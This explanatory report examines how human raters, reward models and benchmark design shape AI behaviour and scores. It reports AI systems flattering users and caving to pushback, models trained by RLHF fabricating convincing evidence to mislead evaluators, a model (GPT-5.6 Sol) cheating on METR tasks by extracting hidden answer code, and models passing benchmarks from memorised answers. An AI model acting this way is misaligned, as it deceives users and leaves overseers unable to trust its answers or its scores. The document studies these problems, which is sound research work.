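Raters could also change the result by lying. If the six pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40 per cent of its comparisons and C 50 per cent, so A would come first.

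As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the labels depend on something hidden. They tried this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they combined the two sets of labels without marking which was which, the answers explained 0.53 of the variation, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone.

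The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chat system into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels ranked the harmful answer above a safe one 25 per cent of the time. The best of the new models did so 13 per cent of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. When they didn't use the low end, it did worse than the ordinary model, at 32 per cent. The method can therefore reveal a conflict, but the developer still has to decide how to resolve it.

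### Could strain shift many raters together?

Hidden context could also include how raters feel while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material or bad working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction, so the errors wouldn't cancel. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured any such effect.

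They extend the Bradley-Terry model by letting an answer's reward depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

The reward model is trained on labels from raters in different states. In the simplest case, strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the probability of choosing answer A by δ in those labels, so the overall probability changes by fδ. Suppose unstrained raters are evenly divided between a very comforting answer and a more measured one. If strain affects 20 per cent of the labels and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, its overall share rises from 50 to 53 per cent.

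That corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.12, but training can enlarge its effect. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, it would give the comforting one 53 per cent of the time after training at β = 1 and 62 per cent of the time at β = 4. Nobody knows realistic values for f and δ, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Correlation between the raters' errors doesn't change the average shift of 3 points, but it makes the shift harder to detect because it reduces the effective number of raters, as it does for examiners. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. The typical chance error in an evenly divided vote would then be about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6, which is enough to hide a shift of 3. Checking the reward model against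 new labels from the same strained raters wouldn't reveal the shift either, because those labels would also contain it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

1. Raters who have seen more distressing material will increasingly prefer answers that validate the user's feelings unconditionally.
2. In the trained models, this style will be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
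3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions will differ most on distressing prompts.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models will give more validation for each suggestion of practical help.
5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models will more often offer support instead of a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. A developer could produce the other patterns deliberately by training a model to be warm towards distressed users, so finding them wouldn't show that strain caused them.

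The planned pilot study has a similar limit. It would use 200 prompts to compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, and check whether the proposed measures of emotional style work. GPT-4o, another language model, supplied preference ratings for one stage of Tulu 3's training, so the study couldn't show how human raters' strain affects their labels.

The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Researchers and journalists have documented severe strain among content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, but there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The mood experiments on teachers gave mixed results, and none tested whether distress makes people prefer comforting replies. A company could test this more directly by having raters judge the same pairs of answers after either neutral or distressing work, with the order randomized. Kopteva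 and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments of this general kind, but warn that such experiments would need ethical review because they could harm the raters again.

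## What have models trained on human ratings been found to learn from their raters?

Training can amplify a preference that raters share, but a trait in a finished model may also come from somewhere else. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and in supervised fine-tuning it then learns to imitate example answers. Developers usually train it on preference labels only after that. A chat system that agrees with whatever its users say could have picked up the habit at any of these stages, so the habit alone doesn't show that raters caused it. Better evidence would show that raters' labels favour agreement and that training on those labels made the model agree more often.

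### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five chat systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The systems gave warmer feedback on an argument or a poem if the user claimed to like it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. These systems are old now, but the researchers also looked for a cause in the raters' labels.

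They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the rater's choice from the features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the difference in reward calculated from named features. It predicted 71 per cent of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

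Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The weights describe only an association, since answers that match the user's beliefs may also be better in some way that none of the 23 features captures. GPT-4 may also have misjudged some of the pairs.

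Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, comparing sycophantic answers that agreed with the user's mistake against truthful answers that corrected it. The model rated the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favoured the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had selected each one as the best of 4,096 attempts and hadn't done the same for the corrections.

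Crowd-workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they weren't the people who held the mistaken belief. Many who chose the false answer probably did so because it convinced them rather than because they enjoyed being agreed with. If so, giving raters more time and reference material would help more than warning them against flattery.

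Selecting answers with Claude 2's preference model made some forms of sycophancy less common, but biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model had already shown sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and its preference model had learned partly from an AI's judgements about harmlessness. Raters therefore seem to have contributed to sycophancy in these systems, but they weren't the only source.

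### When models start to give in

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which models begin to agree with users. They tested 13 saved versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four were base models, which had only been pretrained. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B."

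Most earlier studies counted how often a model changed its answer. Yao and colleagues argue that this mixes up how far a suggestion moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. They therefore measured two quantities:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested one 20 per cent. The gap between their log probabilities is ln 3, or about 1.1, so a push of 1.5 changes the answer. After further training, the model might give the two answers 95 per cent and 1 per cent, a gap of about 4.6. A push of 3 would leave that answer unchanged, although it is twice as large.

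All the base models gave some weight to a suggestion in the question, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source, though no rater had taught them to. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a professor's opinion is evidence.

Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When the user replied with a bare objection such as "Are you sure?", the base models largely kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped them more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, whereas someone weighing the objection as evidence would have given up the firmly held ones less often.

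Even this behaviour can't be blamed on preference labels alone, because two of the versions with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training also gave in more than their base models. People may still be responsible, since they write or choose many of the example answers used in fine-tuning. The later versions don't isolate the effect of human raters either, because they include Tulu 3, whose preference ratings came partly from GPT-4o.

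Researchers disagree about when the behaviour begins. According to Yao et al., Genadi et al. found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, while Blank et al. found that the tendency to give in grew mainly during preference training. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers converse with base models, which aren't trained for conversation.

"Sycophancy" may also cover several behaviours. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations where a model was under social pressure. A program that saw only the answers could identify the kind 57.8 per cent of the time, but the three kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from its fourteenth layer onwards. Training that removes one kind might therefore leave another in place. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025),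 in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the field and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

Sycophancy may also affect users after the conversation ends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues, cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), report that sycophantic AI promotes dependence and makes people's intentions less prosocial. A rater comparing two answers couldn't record such effects, because they wouldn't have happened yet.

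### Lists, jargon and vagueness

A reward model can also favour a style that people don't like. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by making pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They needed such pairs because these features usually occur with others. For example, an answer full of technical terms may also come from a better-informed writer.

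The researchers made each pair by having a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions and discarded the original, because the reward models might otherwise have responded to the polish that rewriting adds. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority vote on each pair with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset.

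The reward models tended to favour these features, with an average correlation of +0.36 between the features and the models' choices, while people slightly tended to reject them (−0.12). For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people's majority vote on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

The results differed widely between features, which the averages don't show. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did. In a sample of the training data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one of the two answers had one, so the reward models probably learned this preference from raters. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

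Raters' slight preference for jargon may have been enough to teach reward models to favour it. In training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18. But a reward model that has learned even this small bonus will always rank the answer with jargon higher if the two answers differ in nothing else.

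This explanation works less well for vagueness. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the raters' choices in the training data as with the new judges' choices, yet the reward models favoured vague answers far more often than the judges did. The reward models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies vagueness, such as covering many aspects of a question.

Some of the disagreement between people and reward models is noise in the human votes. If 60 per cent of people preferred one answer in every pair, the majority of three randomly chosen people would pick that answer 65 per cent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A reward model that always chose the more popular answer would still disagree with 35 per cent of those majority votes. The average disagreement in the study was 39.4 per cent, so that figure alone is weak evidence. The consistent lean towards jargon and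 vagueness is better evidence, because random mistakes by the judges wouldn't produce it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the reward models' lean towards unwanted features by adding training examples in which an answer raters had chosen beat a rejected answer rewritten to contain one of those features. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy, because the models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did. A developer who still wants the reward model to reject flattery that people like would be applying their own judgement rather than the raters'.

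### Answers that look right

Raters can also reward a false answer because they can't tell that it is false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more common. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the evaluators' mistakes before and after the model went through RLHF.

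The question-answering model was trained separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of answers to such questions and one that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6.0 percentage points with the first and 9.4 with the second. For programs, the share rose by 14.3 points. The share of answers and programs that were correct barely changed.

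| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with only two options, so they would have done better by guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer checking the programs afterwards, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when it defended a wrong answer.

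The trained model's programs also became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent, but the evaluator easily found its fault.

The researchers had too few human judgements to train the programming model on them directly, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The experiment therefore shows what can happen if a model learns from checks as shallow as the evaluators' own.

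Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. It doesn't show how much of the flaw came from the raters and how much from the reward model's imperfect copy of their judgements. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit.

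These models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators weren't specialists in the subjects of the passages. A stronger model might give fewer wrong answers, and so have fewer chances to mislead, but it might also argue for them more convincingly.

### Whose opinions does a reward model favour?

Survey questions without a right answer can show whose opinions a reward model's scores resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models survey questions with their possible answers, converted the rewards into percentages and compared them with the answers of different groups of Americans. On the measure of similarity, 1 meant a perfect match.

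Overall agreement depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups, from most to least agreement, was similar for all seven. The models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. If raters caused this, we would have to explain why raters for several separate projects shared those opinions.

A simpler explanation may be that reward models that give answers almost equal rewards seem to share the views of whichever groups are most evenly divided. Suppose a reward model gives two answers the same reward, which converts to 50 per cent each. Its match is 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.60 with a group that splits 90 to 10, although it favours neither answer. Groups with more extreme political views had some of the worst matches, as we would expect if this were happening. Elle doesn't trace the results to the raters,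 and telling a reward model which group to represent had little effect.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence about causes, because they kept the raters' labels the same. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers used reward models built from each to score every possible one-word reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built from Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built from Llama gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

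Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The difference narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The original models had already differed in the same way before any preference training. Since the labels were the same, the raters couldn't have caused the difference.

The labels still had some influence. In another set of experiments, the difference between Llama and Gemma shrank with more preference data, and about 100,000 comparisons largely offset it. The same amount didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third family of models. Most preference labels probably have little to do with whether love is greater than freedom, so the original model's leanings could be expected to survive on that question. One-word answers are also very different from ordinary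 chat. But a developer who recruits raters with the right mix of values can't assume that the reward model will have the same mix.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints that the updated model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail.

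OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave each signal, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a correction scores 1 point more than a flattering answer on the main signal, and the flattering answer scores 1.5 points more on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 70 per cent of the weight, the correction scores higher overall by (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 1.5), or 0.25 points. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.25 points. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the result depends on weights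 that the designer chose, as it did with the essay's marks for argument and spelling.

Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI measured their reaction partly with the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that supplied training data, so any preference for flattery among users would have raised the test results too. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

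The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

We can't be sure how much of this was due to users' ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would require retraining the model without it, which OpenAI hasn't reported doing. Fortune (2025) mentions a hacker who thought differences between the system prompts from before and after the rollback might explain the flattery, but OpenAI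 had rewritten the prompt to reduce the problem, so we would expect differences whatever the cause.

Still, the explanation is plausible. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own plans and opinions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters are most biased towards agreement in this situation. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so if the ratings were responsible, they outweighed those guidelines.

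OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the numbers look good. It also planned to invite some users to try updates early and to give testers' impressions more weight. Relying more on human judgement seems reasonable after testers noticed something that the measurements did not show, though testers can also object to a change merely because they are used to the old version.

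OpenAI also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help if people tire of flattery or discover that it led them to a bad decision. It would help less if, as Cheng and colleagues report, sycophantic AI makes people dependent on it, because a dependent user might keep giving it good ratings for months.

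## Does a fixed answer key keep judgement out of exams and AI benchmarks?

A fixed answer key keeps judgement out of the marking, but people still choose the questions, decide which answers are right and what counts as success, and set the pass mark. Many examinations use questions with one right answer, and a computer compares each response with the key, so no marker's taste or mood can affect the score. Most AI benchmarks work in a similar way. Severe examiners and users who enjoy flattery matter less when nobody has to rate the answers.

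### Choosing the questions

In the early twentieth century, the American psychologist Lewis Terman adapted a French intelligence test into the Stanford-Binet for use in the United States. According to *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls, 35 Years of Evolution in France*, Terman reported that girls had slightly higher IQs than boys between the ages of 5 and 13, and that boys did better only at 14. David Wechsler later found no significant difference between men's and women's total scores on his test for adults. But the paper says some researchers attribute these results to the choice of tests, because both psychologists had left out ones on which women did worse.

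The mix of questions on a test can determine which group scores higher, even if a computer marks every answer perfectly. Suppose girls on average get 60 per cent of questions about words right and 50 per cent of questions about shapes, while boys do the reverse. On a test with 40 questions of each kind, both groups average 44 out of 80. With 60 questions about words and 20 about shapes, girls average 46 and boys 42. With 20 about words and 60 about shapes, those averages are swapped.

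Balancing the questions is reasonable if there is no reason to think one kind measures intelligence better than the other. But a designer who balances them so that the sexes score alike can't use the equal scores as evidence that the sexes are equally intelligent. Including every available question wouldn't avoid the problem, because the result would depend on how many questions of each kind people happened to write.

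Designers of AI benchmarks face the same choice. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the benchmark articles defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8 per cent of those definitions as contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible definitions. So only about 41 per cent of the articles gave a widely agreed definition.

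In 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, the designers took questions only from datasets that were already easy to get, a practice called convenience sampling. Another 27.0 per cent relied on it in part, although the paper later gives 27.0 per cent as the total. Convenience sampling can limit what a benchmark measures. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark made from AIME questions therefore can't show how well a model handles larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues note are difficult for language models.

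The reviewers had to use their own judgement too. Two people reviewed each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, this corresponds to agreeing 76 per cent of the time. Other reviewers might have reached a figure noticeably different from 47.8 per cent, but they would probably still have found many contested definitions.

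### Do benchmarks with the same name measure the same thing?

We can check whether different tests of reasoning give similar results even if nobody agrees on a definition of reasoning. Testing specialists check whether a test's results correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and less strongly with those of tests of different traits (discriminant validity). For example, people's heights measured with a new ruler should correlate strongly with their heights measured with other rulers, and less strongly with their weights, even though tall people tend to weigh more.

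In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks said to measure similar qualities and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished the models and four whose results depended on how models formatted their answers, which left 48.

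Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, usually ranked the models in a similar order. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as they agreed with one another. A developer who reports high scores for both may therefore be reporting one general ability twice. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability from their comparison, so they may have missed a smaller difference between reasoning and knowledge.

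Agreement was much weaker between safety benchmarks. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were close to zero or negative. The benchmarks may still be sound, because bias may consist of several separate faults, and a model could have one without the others. But someone who wants the least biased model could get a different answer from each benchmark.

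One widely used bias benchmark, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it has learned a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, and they could raise the model's score by improving its reasoning.

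Desai and colleagues also distinguished three question formats: multiple choice, written answers that a program matches to a key, and written answers that a language model grades. A shared format was about twice as strong a predictor of how closely two benchmarks agreed as a shared subject was. When they reduced the formats to two groups, graded by a language model or not, a shared subject no longer predicted closer agreement.

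Benchmarks can separate two qualities if designers set out to do so. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark, so researchers created separate tests of over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. These tests separated the two qualities as intended, because models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal. A developer who reports only one of these scores can make a model look safer or more helpful than reporting both would.

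### When the answer key is wrong

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and scores one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

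Epoch AI released a new version in June, after people had checked the flagged problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Since 338 remain, the previous version must have had 350, so the update dealt with errors in 147, or 42 per cent.

Errors like these tend to lower the scores of strong candidates more than those of weak ones. Suppose the answer key to a 100-problem test has 10 wrong answers. A mathematician who can solve every problem scores 90 instead of 100. Another who can solve half of them, spread evenly through the test, scores 45 instead of 50. The gap between them falls from 50 points to 45. If a third candidate scores 95, she must have given some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because she had seen it.

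Marking code may seem to require less judgement, because a computer can run it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives the existing code and a description of a fault, and it solves the problem only if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 after asking three engineers to check each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

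OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems, chosen because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently over 64 runs of the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function called "get_annotation", although the description never mentioned that name and a programmer could fix the bug without it. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

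The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. Tests that reject correct repairs make problems harder to solve, so we would expect to find them mainly in this group. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500 would be faulty, or 16 per cent. Choosing problems this way would also miss most tests that are too easy to pass, because o3 would have solved those problems consistently.

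If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could legitimately score more than about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a feature that the hidden tests required but that came from a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems, so they had probably seen those problems in training. A model that remembers the answer can therefore pass a faulty test that a model solving the problem independently would fail.

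Keeping the problems private makes this less likely, but someone then has to decide who may see them. OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, even though the benchmark is used to test its own models.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly faulty. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 (27.4 per cent) to be broken, while a separate team of engineers judged that 249 (34.1 per cent) were. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken.

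The two reviews differed partly because the reviewers had to judge what a programmer could reasonably work out from the description and the surrounding code, and engineers may disagree about whether a test is fair. Most of the tasks that passed the filter didn't get this closer review, so the true number could be higher.

Subtracting the broken tasks doesn't give the highest honest score, because it leaves 70 per cent and the best models had reached 80.3. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the engineers thought the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Models may also have guessed or remembered some of the details that other tests required. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and, The Decoder notes, didn't name another replacement. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index.

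### What counts as success?

Sometimes the answer is correct but the evaluator has to decide whether the model reached it fairly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR therefore calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

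| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 per cent, and counting it as success gives 70 per cent. Leaving those four tasks out gives three successes in six, or 50 per cent. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so the first rule puts the horizon below the length of these tasks, the second puts it above, and the third puts it at exactly that length.

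METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants working software, since code that copies the expected answer is useless to them. But a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting them all as successes may overestimate it. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the designer may influence the behaviour as well as deciding how to score it.

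A designer also has to decide what help a model may have. The organisation ARC Prize created ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, to test how well a model learns without instructions. A program called a harness shows the model each position and sends its moves back to the game. Models are scored on how many moves they make compared with how many people needed, so a model that finishes every game but takes many more moves than people did won't get full marks.

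OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness had made its models look worse than they were. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI's products use both settings.

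ARC Prize then tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on a set of games that isn't fully public. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different levels of reasoning effort.

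| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. Both harnesses are defensible. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's settings, which better predict how its models will perform for customers. Similarly, whether an examiner should let pupils use a calculator depends on whether she wants to know how well they do arithmetic or how well they will solve problems at work.

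ARC Prize now reports both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* identifies the harness for each result. Reporting both is more useful than arguing about which score is the real one, but people can still compare scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW had also made this comparison.

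### Where to set the pass mark

Even with a perfect answer key, someone has to decide what score is good enough. Many licensing exams use a method named after William Angoff. Each judge imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score she expects the candidate to get. The board then averages the judges' totals to set the pass mark.

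Suppose two judges do this for a 50-question exam and, for simplicity, each judge gives the same estimate to all the questions in a group.

| Questions | Judge A's estimate | Judge B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy questions | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 moderate questions | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 10 hard questions | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Expected total | 36 | 30 |

Judge A's total is (20 × 0.90) + (20 × 0.70) + (10 × 0.40), or 36, and judge B's total is 30. The pass mark is the average of the two totals, 33. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 34 and a standard deviation of 5, about 62 per cent will pass. If judge A alone set the pass mark, about 38 per cent would pass, and if judge B alone set it, about 82 per cent would.

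The judges may disagree because they misjudge how hard some questions are. The board can correct this by showing them how real candidates did. But the judges may also have different ideas of what a barely competent candidate is like, and they can't learn from candidates' results which idea is right. Adding more judges wouldn't remove severity they all share. The board may also want to move the pass mark to allow for the harm that passing an incompetent candidate could do.

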